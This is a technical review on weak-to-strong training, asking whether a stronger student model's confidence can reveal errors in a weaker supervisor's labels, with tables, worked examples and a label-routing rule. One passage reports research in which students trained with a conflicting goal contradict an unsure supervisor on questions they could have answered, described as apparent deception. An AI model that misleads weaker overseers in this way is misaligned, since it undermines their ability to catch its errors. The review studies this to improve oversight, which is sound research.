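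Overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 12 models with their accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 points on the hard tasks, and the gap was wider on the hard tasks for all 12 models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in 11 models and traces it to 1977 research on people, where psychologists called it the hard-easy effect. Part of the effect may be a statistical artefact. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, and so look too high on hard items and too low on easy ones. Either way, a confidence threshold such as 0.8 that works on ordinary items will let through many more wrong answers on hard ones.

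Most of these experiments used ordinary pretrained or chat models, which had never learned from weak labels. A student trained on weak labels has further reasons to go wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that students often end up less accurate than their supervisors when the test data differ from the training data. By the precision formula for two-answer tasks, most of such a student's disagreements with its supervisor would be its own errors, and only its confidence could identify the disagreements where the supervisor was wrong.

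### What weak labels do to the student's calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how far a student's calibration can drift from its supervisor's. They use a measure closely related to expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For yes/no items, their theorem amounts to

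$$\left|\,\text{student's ECE} - \text{supervisor's ECE}\,\right| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the average KL divergence between the weak labels and the student's predictions.

The bound limits the student's calibration error closely only when the student barely disagrees with the supervisor. At $d = 0$ the student copies the supervisor's probabilities exactly and so inherits its calibration. Suppose instead that the supervisor gives 0.7 on every item and the student gives 0.5. Then $d$ is about 0.08 and the right-hand side of the bound is 0.28, so if the supervisor's ECE is 0.05, the student's could be anything from 0 to 0.33. Under the theorem, a student that disagrees enough to be useful as an error detector could therefore be almost perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident.

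Yao and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the more harmless of two replies. Larger students were worse calibrated than smaller ones. As the supervisor got better, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. The researchers also trained some students for more epochs to make them imitate their supervisors more closely. Accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's level, and GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base.

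That last result is a problem for choosing a student by its calibration. Longer training made the students better calibrated but worse at the task, because they were turning into copies of their supervisors. A copy may be very well calibrated and still unable to find its supervisor's mistakes.

The experiments also provide little evidence about hard items, since even the smallest supervisors were over 90% accurate. Easy items also dominate an average like ECE. If a student is 95% confident and 95% accurate on 800 easy items, and 90% confident but 60% accurate on 200 hard ones, its ECE is only 0.06.

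### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

By the Bayes rule, a confident student should be trusted most when the supervisor is unsure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that trust is misplaced. The supervisor was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each item was a pair of replies to a prompt, one of which human annotators had marked as safer or less harmful.

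Each model's confidence score is the difference between the per-token probabilities it gives the two replies, converted to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the model strongly favours the reply the annotators preferred, and 0.5 means no preference. A blind-spot error is a pair on which the student scores below 0.25, and so is confidently wrong, while the supervisor scores between 0.25 and 0.75. The blind-spot score is the share of the student's errors that are blind-spot errors.

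The supervisor learned from human preferences either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It then relabelled 5,000 new pairs. The student learned from these weak labels either by SFT on the chosen replies or by reinforcement learning, which is called RLAIF when the feedback comes from an AI. Osooli and colleagues ran all four combinations on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

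They also report a broader score that includes pairs on which the supervisor was confidently wrong too. The last column here is the difference between the two scores, which is the share of the student's errors that both models made with confidence.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student's variance | Blind-spot errors | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
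| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 7.3% | 22.7% |

Blind-spot errors were rare in most settings, but in one, on PKU-SafeRLHF, they made up almost half of the student's errors. The same pipeline had a much lower blind-spot score on HH-RLHF, where the supervisor was also confidently wrong on most of the items that the student got confidently wrong. Searching through the disagreements between student and supervisor cannot find these shared errors.

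Osooli and colleagues looked for a quantity that could predict blind-spot errors. The best was the student's variance, which measures how much its scores vary when the supervisor relabels the same prompts several times. Across the eight settings, its rank correlation with the blind-spot score was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. The covariance between the two models' scores had a lower correlation, 0.60. Variance is attractive as a warning sign because it can be computed without correct answers.

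That correlation comes from only eight settings, a limitation Osooli and colleagues acknowledge. It is also partly built into the definitions, since a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can have neither a high variance nor a confident error. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance didn't have the most blind-spot errors. And because variance is a property of the whole student, a developer could at most use it as a reason to distrust that student's confidence in general, not to identify the disagreements on which the student is wrong.

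A more basic problem is that the students were hardly better than guessing. They chose the wrong reply in 2,339 to 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 44% to 53%. The likely reason is that the confidence score measures how probable the model finds a reply. That depends largely on how natural the text looks, which has little to do with whether the reply is safe. The study's definition of blind-spot errors is useful, but its results are a poor estimate of how often a competent student would make them.

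The blind-spot score also has the wrong denominator for error detection, because it doesn't depend on how often the student was confidently right when the supervisor was unsure. In the worst setting, the student was confidently wrong on about 1,070 pairs where the supervisor was unsure. If it was confidently right on 2,000 other pairs where the supervisor was unsure, its confident choices would be correct about two times in three. If it was confidently right on only 1,000, they would be no better than a coin flip.

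A student may also make confident errors because it is learning a conflicting goal at the same time. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained students on a weak supervisor's harmlessness labels together with a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness, using models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. Some items a student got wrong with the conflicting goal but right without it. The paper's "deception score" is the share of these on which the supervisor was less than 75% confident in the right answer but the strong ceiling was at least 75% confident, so the student could have known the answer. When the models learned to score replies, this share was around 0.2 or higher, and sometimes above 0.5. It rose as the gap between the models widened, and faster than the number of items that the conflicting goal made the student get wrong. Training only on weak labels that were both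 correct and confident didn't help, but passing the supervision through a model of intermediate size helped somewhat. "Deception" is a strong word for this, because the pattern can be explained without intent. Weak labels are least certain and most often wrong on these items, so a competing goal can most easily change the student's answers there. But a student trained this way can contradict an unsure supervisor on a question it could have answered correctly, and anyone relying on the student's superior knowledge would take that for a supervisor error.

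### A direct test

Every weak-to-strong experiment with correct answers already produces the kinds of data the missing experiment needs: the weak label, the student's probability and the right answer for each test item. The remaining work is to sort the items properly.

Difficulty has to be measured for each model separately. Human ratings are a poor substitute, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows that what is hard for people and what is hard for a model diverge further as the model reasons for longer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) takes a better approach, estimating the difficulty of benchmark questions from the answers of thousands of language models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

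For a weak-to-strong pair, one could train several more copies of the small and large models on correct answers, each on a different part of the data. An item's difficulty for the supervisor would be the share of small copies that get it wrong, and its difficulty for the student would be the share of large copies that do. This calculation would have to exclude the supervisor and student being tested, because otherwise the student's own errors would help define which items are hard for it and so would fall in the hard group by construction.

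This gives four groups: items that are easy for both models, and the three kinds of hard item described earlier. The measure for each group is the AUROC of the student's confidence for ranking supervisor errors above student errors, using only disagreements on items the student didn't train on.

A single AUROC for all disagreements would be misleading. In the invented example below, the student has the same confidence on every disagreement within a group.

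| | Student's confidence | Supervisor errors | Student errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier disagreements | 0.95 | 90 | 10 |
| Harder disagreements | 0.70 | 50 | 50 |

Within each group, the student's confidence can't separate the two kinds of error, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 disagreements the AUROC is 0.74, but only because the student is more confident on easier items and the supervisor's errors are more common among the easier disagreements. Sorting the hard disagreements by the student's confidence would therefore do no better than chance.

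The comparison should also keep the subject, format and number of answer options the same, to avoid the problems with the maths and medical results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* offers a good example. Its LifeEval task has a model guess a person's age at death and state how confident it is that the true age is within a certain range. Widening the range makes the question easier and leaves everything else the same.

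Sample size is a practical obstacle, because disagreements on hard items are only a fraction of the data. In the invented hard subset from earlier, 1,000 items gave 250 disagreements, 150 of them supervisor errors. With that many disagreements, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result of 0.57 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the standard error would take about 4,000 hard items. The test would also need several training runs per student, because many predictions flipped between runs in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

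The test would be worth running on P(IK) and on the different versions of the student described earlier, because any of these signals might still separate the two kinds of error on hard items where the others fail.

The AUROC needed for confidence to be useful depends on what happens to the flagged labels. Suppose 60% of the hard disagreements are supervisor errors, as in the invented subset, and the student's confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of error. With an AUROC of 0.55, supervisor errors would make up about 66% of the fifth of disagreements where the student is most confident, hardly more than the 60% expected in a random selection. With an AUROC of 0.7, they would make up about 82%.

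## Do other signals find wrong weak labels better?

Student confidence can't reveal errors that the student shares with its supervisor. In the invented hard subset, these made up 250 of the 400 wrong labels. Signals that don't depend on the student's answer could reveal these shared errors.

Most studies use these signals to choose which weak labels to train on, then report the student's accuracy, which is an insensitive measure of error detection. Suppose 20% of the weak labels are wrong, and a detector flags 10% of the labels, half of which are wrong. It finds errors at 2.5 times the rate of random checking, but dropping the flagged labels raises label accuracy only from 80% to 83%, which may barely affect the student.

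### The supervisor's own confidence

Every weak label comes with a probability, so the supervisor's confidence is already available. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. On both language tasks and chess puzzles, this helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The filter probably stopped helping because it discarded at least 80% of the data, while a large student already resists many of the errors of a moderately good supervisor. Poor calibration doesn't explain the result, since the supervisors' probabilities were usually well calibrated.

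In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), Guo and Yang had more success using Llama-7B as the supervisor on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and MMLU. They measured the supervisor's uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the supervisor spreads its probability over several answers. Labels with low entropy were more often right, and filtering by entropy improved the students even on a small sample of the data. A model of that size and age gets many of these questions wrong, so filtering may again have helped because the labels were poor.

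Training can also postpone low-confidence labels instead of discarding them. One method, found by Wen and colleagues' AI agents, trains the student for two epochs on the more confident half of the weak labels, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68 on chat preferences. The hand-tuned baselines, one of which used only confident labels, reached at most 0.23, though the agents' scores benefited from PGR feedback.

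Supervisor confidence misses the errors that the supervisor makes confidently, and it can measure something other than whether a label is correct. Lewis and Fu (2026), in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, studied models that estimate where a person in a video is looking. When the person was looking at an object, a vision-language model named it, and a detector located it in the frame and scored the match. Lewis and Fu replaced the lowest-scoring 52% of detector labels with human annotations.

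Replacing the low-scoring labels reduced the average error of the object labels from 0.259 to 0.134, measured as distance in an image scaled to 1 by 1. Replacing the same number at random reduced it to 0.118, so the low-scoring labels were, if anything, more accurate than randomly chosen ones. In six comparisons, students trained after confidence-guided replacement never did significantly better than those trained after random replacement, and they did significantly worse in two.

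The detector's score probably reflects how well the box fits the object's name. But the vision-language model chose that name without knowing whose gaze to follow, so the detector could give a high score to an object that nobody was looking at. This wasn't weak-to-strong training, because the student was smaller than its teacher, but any supervisor's probability can mislead in this way if it measures something slightly different from what matters.

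### Reading the supervisor's activations

A supervisor's internal activations may contain evidence about its answer that its stated probability doesn't reflect. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi use that evidence to filter weak labels.

1. Have the supervisor answer questions from a source dataset that has correct answers, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Save the supervisor's hidden state, meaning the numbers in its last layer, at the final token of each answer.
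3. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict the mark from the hidden state.
4. Have the supervisor label the target questions, which have no correct answers, and score each label with the trust function.
5. Train the student on the highest-scoring labels.

The supervisor has to process the target questions anyway, so scoring adds almost no computation. However, the trust function needs marked answers for training. On chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 marked answers, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. The main results below come from a separate evaluation.

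| Target questions | Source of marked answers | Supervisor | AUROC | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests | MMLU | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 98% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K | Gemma 3 1B | 0.84 | 95% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 69% |
| Chess puzzles | other puzzles from the same set | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95% |

The average score of 0.92 for multiple-choice tests is probably too high. It combines scores of almost exactly 1.00 on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA with 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on Social IQa. The near-perfect scores are hard to believe when the supervisor gets only about half of such questions right.

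The source data may explain the near-perfect scores. The team describes MMLU as having about 100,000 labelled examples, but MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions. The larger training file distributed with it includes questions from other tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the team used that file, the trust function had already trained on many of the questions it was scoring. The team instead credits the amount of data for the high average, but that wouldn't explain why the near-perfect scores fall on exactly these three tests. The results on SciQ and Social IQa are a safer guide, and with a different supervisor, OLMo 2 1B, the scores there were only 0.78 and 0.69.

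The Omni-MATH result bears more directly on hard items, because the trust function was trained on easier problems. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.83 for three sizes of Qwen3 supervisor, but, as with the pooled disagreements earlier, part of that may come from separating easy items from hard ones. About two-thirds of the Omni-MATH problems are rated 4 or more for difficulty. With the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor, only 51 of the 416 labels that the trust function selected were for those problems, and only about 10 of the 51 were right, compared with about 80% of the selected labels for the easiest problems, rated below 2. With the two larger supervisors, about 44% of the selected labels for the harder problems were right. Random picks would probably have done worse, but most of the selected labels for the harder problems were still wrong.

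Changing the task format reduces performance more. A trust function trained on chess moves had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

The team compared the trust function with other signals by training students on equal numbers of weak labels, selected in different ways. This table gives the students' percentage accuracy for four of the pairs. A reward model is a separate model that scores an answer's quality from its text.

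| Labels selected by | Multiple choice, OLMo 2 1B → 13B | Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | Maths, Qwen3 1.7B → 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Supervisor's probability | 75.1 | 85.7 | 37.5 | 20.7 |
| Supervisor's confidence in words | – | – | 33.4 | 18.7 |
| Agreement of two supervisors | 76.7 | 85.1 | – | – |
| Reward model | 78.4 | 86.1 | – | 23.3 |
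| Trust function | 80.9 | 87.1 | 44.1 | 22.0 |
| Correct labels, for reference | 81.2 | 87.0 | 39.9 | 22.9 |

In these four pairs, the trust function beat the supervisor's probability by 1.3 to 6.6 points. In another pair, though, a 4-billion-parameter chess student did 1.5 points better with labels chosen by probability. The doubt about overlapping questions also applies to the multiple-choice columns. On maths, the reward model did slightly better than the trust function, but it has 72 billion parameters, about forty times as many as the supervisor. People overseeing a superhuman model couldn't count on having a verifier that much stronger than they are.

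The comparison shows which labels produce the best student. It doesn't report an AUROC for any of the competing methods, and none of those methods uses the student's confidence.

### Agreement among supervisors

Disagreement from a second supervisor can also cast doubt on a label. This check doesn't require known correct answers, but it works only to the extent that the supervisors make different mistakes. Suppose two supervisors are each right on 80% of yes/no items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the items, and 94% of the labels they agree on are right. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 80% of the items, but only 87.5% of those labels are right, and their disagreements expose only half of each supervisor's mistakes.

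Real models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares three vision-language models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, against 26% to 27% by chance. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the official answer. Some of these official answers are probably wrong, while on others the models probably share a mistake, and the vote doesn't show which.

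*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many errors a second opinion misses. A language model labelled 1,065 test items independently and differed from the official answer on 37 of them. A trained classifier got 40% of those 37 items wrong, compared with 12% of the rest, so disagreement did help identify riskier items. But 89% of the classifier's errors were on items where the language model agreed with the official answer. The comparison is only an analogy, because these were a trained model's errors rather than errors in weak labels.

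In the *Trust Functions* experiments, keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed, rather than choosing labels at random, raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student's score by 2 points but lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's by 0.9 points.

### Probes on the student's activations

To find bad labels, EleutherAI used the middle-layer activations of the pretrained student, Llama 3 8B, instead of its answers. The team trained two probes to predict the weak labels from these activations. One predicted each item's label by a vote among the 50 items with the most similar activations, and the other used logistic regression. The team also tried TopoFilter, a published method based on how items with the same label cluster together.

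For each method, the team dropped the 10% of weak labels that the method ranked as most likely to be wrong, then trained the student on the rest. On seven datasets, TopoFilter's first step alone removed more than 10%. Filtering did poorly compared with plain training across the 21 datasets. Training the student on the probes' predictions instead of the weak labels also did poorly on many datasets but occasionally helped.

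One likely reason is that the probes learned from the labels they were supposed to check. Larson and Leach point out that confident learning has the same weakness and so assumes that label errors are rare, but those of a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor usually aren't. EleutherAI suggests another explanation, that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case even a perfect filter would help little. The results are therefore stronger evidence against dropping 10% of the labels than against using probes to find errors.

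The agents of Wen and colleagues did much better with similar ingredients. Their method, called overlap density, scores each weak label by four things:

- whether a probe trained on other items can predict the label from the student's activations
- whether the items with the most similar activations have the same label
- how many other items have similar activations
- whether the supervisor's probability is close to 0.11 or 0.89, on the theory that more extreme values signal a shortcut and less extreme ones signal noise

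The student then trains on the top-scoring half, balanced between the two answers. The PGR was 0.75 on chat preferences. But the method tends to select labels that are predictable from the student's representation, so it would also tend to keep systematic errors that the student can learn.

### What filtering throws away

Supervisors tend to be right on easy items, so a filter that keeps trustworthy labels mostly keeps easy items. In the chess experiments, the trust function chose lower-rated puzzles than either random choice or the supervisor's confidence. To test the effect of this, the team trained other students on random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the trust function's selection. This recovered most of the trust function's advantage for a 1.7-billion-parameter student but none of it for a 14-billion-parameter one, so easier puzzles explain only part of the benefit.

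Leaving out hard items can hurt a model even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models did well on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they were no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, accuracy generally rose as the team included harder training items, although large models often did well with only easy ones. Hase and colleagues, however, found that models trained on easy data often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data.

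Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured how filtering changes a set of maths problems. They sampled ten answers to each question from the supervisor and kept the question only if the most common answer came up often enough. Raising this threshold made the kept labels more accurate. But on MATH, it also lowered the average difficulty of the kept problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the threshold rose, the students first improved and then got worse.

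Their remedy uses the student's confidence on the questions the supervisor's filter discards. After training on the kept labels, the student answers each discarded question several times. Its most common answer becomes the new label if it comes up often enough, and the original model is then trained again on both the kept and the new labels. The table gives the GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student supervised by the 8-billion-parameter version.

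| Threshold for the supervisor's labels | Supervisor's labels only | Adding the student's consistent answers | Adding all of the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 |

Plain training reached 75.2% accuracy, and the reported PGRs imply a strong-ceiling accuracy of about 80.4%. Adding all the student's answers never helped, but adding only the consistent ones helped at every threshold. With 1,319 test questions, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is regular enough to take seriously.

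This suggests that the student's confidence can be informative on items that are hard for the supervisor, but many of these items may have been easy for the 70-billion-parameter student. She et al. found that the same kind of consistency was almost useless on specialist medical questions that were hard for the model itself.

### Comparing signals on the same labels

Nobody appears to have compared how many errors a student-side signal and a supervisor-side signal find in the same weak labels. The closest comparison is on SciQ, where P(IK), the signal of Lang and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.89 and the trust function had 0.78 to 0.85. But P(IK) predicts whether a 14-billion-parameter student is right, and the trust function predicts whether a much smaller supervisor is right, so these numbers don't show which would find more bad labels.

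Wen and colleagues' agents found methods that mix the two kinds of signal in different ways. All five PGRs were measured with the small Qwen models on chat preferences.

| Method | Signal from the student | Signal from the supervisor | What it does with doubtful labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | probe trained without labels | confidence | rarely samples them | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | preferences before training | confidence | moves them towards the student's view | 0.78 |
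| Overlap density | probe and similar items | mid-range confidence | drops them | 0.75 |
| Confident-first curriculum | none | confidence | adds them later | 0.68 |
| Loss-drop smoothing | out-of-fold predictions and fall in loss | none | moves them towards 0.5 | 0.62 |

The consistency probe searches the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. If the probe and the weak label agree, the method uses the more confident of the two. If they disagree, it gives the item very little weight.

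The three methods that use both kinds of signal have the highest PGRs. This suggests that combining the signals may help, but the methods also differ in many other ways. For example, the consistency-probe method averages 16 students and has an extra stage of optimisation.

There is also a theoretical reason to combine the signals. In Bayes' rule, a trust score can replace the supervisor's overall accuracy, as a calibrated supervisor probability can. Suppose the student contradicts a label with confidence 0.7 and the supervisor is right 80% of the time overall. The label then has a 37% chance of being wrong. Replacing the 80% with a trust score of 0.4 for that item raises the chance to 78%, and a score of 0.95 lowers it to 11%. When the student's confidence is moderate, as it often should be on hard items, the trust score could determine which labels look suspect.

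The rule's conditions still apply, and calibration is doubtful on maths. The trust functions had an average calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 on multiple-choice questions and chess, but 0.11 to 0.14 on maths. If the score of 0.4 should have been 0.5, the chance that the label is wrong would be 70% instead of 78%.

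## Should student confidence decide which labels go to an expert?

Experts can settle whether a label is right, but they are expensive and can review only some of the labels. Student confidence is one way to choose which ones. The best items to review depend on whether the developer wants to find as many supervisor errors as possible, end up with the most accurate labels, or train the best student.

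### 500 reviews for 10,000 labels

This example scales the earlier all-items case up to 10,000 yes/no items. The supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 90% accurate, and both are wrong on 600 items. They disagree on 1,800 items, and the weak label is wrong on 1,400 of those. An expert who is always right can review 500 items.

Suppose also that the student's confidence sorts the disagreements well, so that the student is right on 95% of the 500 where it is most confident, 84% of the next 800, and half of the 500 where it is least confident.

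| Where the 500 reviews go | Supervisor errors found | Accuracy if all other weak labels stay | Accuracy if the student's answer replaces the weak label in all other disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 80% | 90% |
| Random labels | 100 | 81% | 90.5% |
| Random disagreements | 389 | 83.9% | 91.1% |
| Most confident disagreements | 475 | 84.75% | 90.25% |
| Least confident disagreements | 250 | 82.5% | 92.5% |

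To find the most supervisor errors, the expert should check the labels the student disagrees with most confidently. This suits someone who wants to study how the supervisor goes wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar search, which flagged preference labels by their estimated effect on the trained model instead of by confidence. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

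If the aim is accurate labels, those same 500 reviews of the student's most confident disagreements add little. Adopting the student's answer in every disagreement already gives 90% accuracy without an expert, which beats every plan that relies on reviews alone. The expert can then improve a label only where the student is wrong, which happens in 25 of those 500 cases. Reviewing 500 randomly chosen agreements would do slightly better, because 7.3% of those labels are wrong. Reviewing the 500 least confident disagreements would correct 250 student errors and raise accuracy to 92.5%.

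Reviewing only the labels on which the student and supervisor disagree can raise label accuracy to at most 94%, because it misses the 600 errors they share. Reaching 94% would take 1,800 reviews, one for every disagreement.

### When the student is no better than the supervisor

Now suppose the 10,000 items are hard. The supervisor and the student are each right on 60% of them, and they share 2,500 errors. They disagree on 3,000 items. Because they are equally accurate, each is right on half of those, and adopting the student's answers leaves accuracy at 60%.

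Reviewing 500 random labels now fixes 200 errors, and reviewing 500 random disagreements fixes 250. The ratio between the two is the share of disagreements that are labelling errors divided by the supervisor's error rate. It was 3.9 in the first example and is only 1.25 here. Agreements are not much safer than disagreements, since 36% of the labels that both models accept are wrong, compared with 50% of those they disagree on.

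Confidence matters more here because only it could make the student's answers worth adopting. Suppose the student is right on 65% of the 1,000 disagreements where it is most confident, half of the next 1,000, and 35% of the rest. Adopting its answers only in the most confident group raises accuracy to 63%, and using the 500 reviews on the middle group raises it further to 65.5%. If confidence doesn't predict whether the student is right, the same reviews raise accuracy only to 62.5%.

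Someone who applied the 95% figure from the first example to these hard items would adopt the same 1,000 answers and expect 50 errors, but 350 of the answers would be wrong.

### A rule for routing labels

For a perfect expert, a review is worth the probability that the label would otherwise have been wrong. For an agreement, that is the probability of a shared error. For a disagreement, let $q$ be the probability that the weak label is wrong. The student's answer is then wrong with probability $1-q$, and after choosing the likelier answer the remaining risk is

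$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

This is largest when $q$ is one half. If the budget is fixed, reviews should go to the labels with the most remaining risk. If reviews have a price instead, let $k$ be the cost of one review divided by the cost of one wrong label. A label is worth reviewing if its remaining risk is above $k$. This gives a routing rule:

1. Set aside some reviews for an audit sample, drawn at random whatever either model's confidence.
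2. Where the student and supervisor agree, keep the label, unless the audit shows that shared errors are common on items of that kind.
3. Where they disagree, adopt the student's answer if $q$ is above $1-k$, and keep the weak label if $q$ is below $k$.
4. Send the remaining disagreements to the expert.

Suppose a wrong label costs as much as five reviews, so $k$ is 0.2. In the first example, the rule keeps the agreements, adopts the student's answer in 1,300 disagreements and sends the 500 least confident to the expert. Without the confidence signal, all 1,800 disagreements would carry the same 22% risk and need review. On the hard items, where even the agreements carry a 36% risk, the rule sends almost everything to the expert.

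By Bayes' rule, $q$ depends on the supervisor's accuracy as well as the student's confidence. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, $q$ is 0.5 when the student's confidence is 0.8 but only 0.23 when it is 0.55. The disagreements most worth reviewing are therefore those where the student's confidence is close to the supervisor's accuracy, rather than close to 0.5.

A theorem in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) supports using two thresholds. It covers a system that uses a weak check's score to decide whether to accept a model's response, reject it, or run a reliable check that takes more resources. If the score is calibrated, at least one optimal policy rejects responses below one threshold, accepts those above another and runs the reliable check on those in between. Calibration isn't enough to make the score useful, because a score that gives every response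 the average probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between responses. The score also has to be sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1.

Lang and colleagues also choose between the student's answer and the weak label for each item, but their method doesn't send doubtful cases to an expert.

### What the audit sample is for

The audit sample is the only part of the rule that can reveal shared errors. In the first example, an audit of 100 random agreements would find about 7 wrong labels, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. An audit of 100 agreements on the hard items would find about 36. A hundred reviews can therefore show whether agreement is trustworthy, but not which of the unreviewed agreements are wrong.

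The audit should also include some confident disagreements in which the rule adopts the student's answer. In the first example, 11.5% of those answers are wrong, so an expert who reviewed 100 of them should find about 12 errors. If the expert found 35, the confidence threshold would be far too low.

The two audits lower final accuracy only slightly, from 92.5% to about 91.7%, if they use 200 of the 500 reviews and the other 300 go to doubtful disagreements.

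*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether a model's labels could be kept when its calibrated confidence was at least 0.9. On a task about empathy, 78% of the items passed that threshold, but only 38.3% of those labels were right, compared with 37.1% for the whole task. On most of the other tasks, confidence still had some value for ranking labels by how likely they were to be right. Only an audit against labels from a trusted source could show that the empathy task was an exception.

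Auditing only the disagreements is enough to show which of two models is more accurate, because their shared errors cancel in the comparison. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) confirms this in 108 comparisons among candidate models. Labelling only the items on which at least two candidates disagreed, about 21% of the data on average, was always enough to determine which was most accurate. It never showed which had the most useful confidence, because that depends on how confident each model is when they all make the same mistake. Finding that out required labels for a further 41–42% of the data, all from items on which the candidates agreed.

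*Accuracy Is Not Value* reaches a similar conclusion for several weak supervisors. The supervisors' disagreements reveal how their errors differ but not the error they share, and that shared error can change which supervisors a student should learn from. The paper also has the encouraging result that the number of correct labels needed to choose among the supervisors depends on how many there are and how much remains unresolved between them, not on the size of the student's representation.

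If the items fall into groups, such as subjects or difficulty levels, the audit can sample some groups more heavily than others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start with little knowledge of where AI predictions are unreliable and move human checks towards the harder tasks as results come in. This matched the precision of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one test and 4.5% fewer in another.

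### Using the audit to set the threshold

A random sample can be used to choose a confidence threshold as well as to detect problems. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for doing this with a guarantee.

1. An expert labels a random sample of the items.
2. For each possible threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on how many errors would enter the dataset if the AI kept every label it was more sure of than that.
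3. The method picks the threshold at which this bound first passes the allowed error, here 5% of the dataset.
4. The expert labels every item on which the AI is less sure.

With at least 95% probability, the finished dataset has no more than 5% errors. This holds even if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, though the expert then has to label more. The table compares this method with trusting the AI whenever its stated uncertainty is below 10%. The text labels came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the image labels from ResNet-152, an older image classifier.

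| Task | AI labels that are wrong | Expert labels saved, with guarantee | Expert labels saved, fixed threshold | Errors, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 21.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

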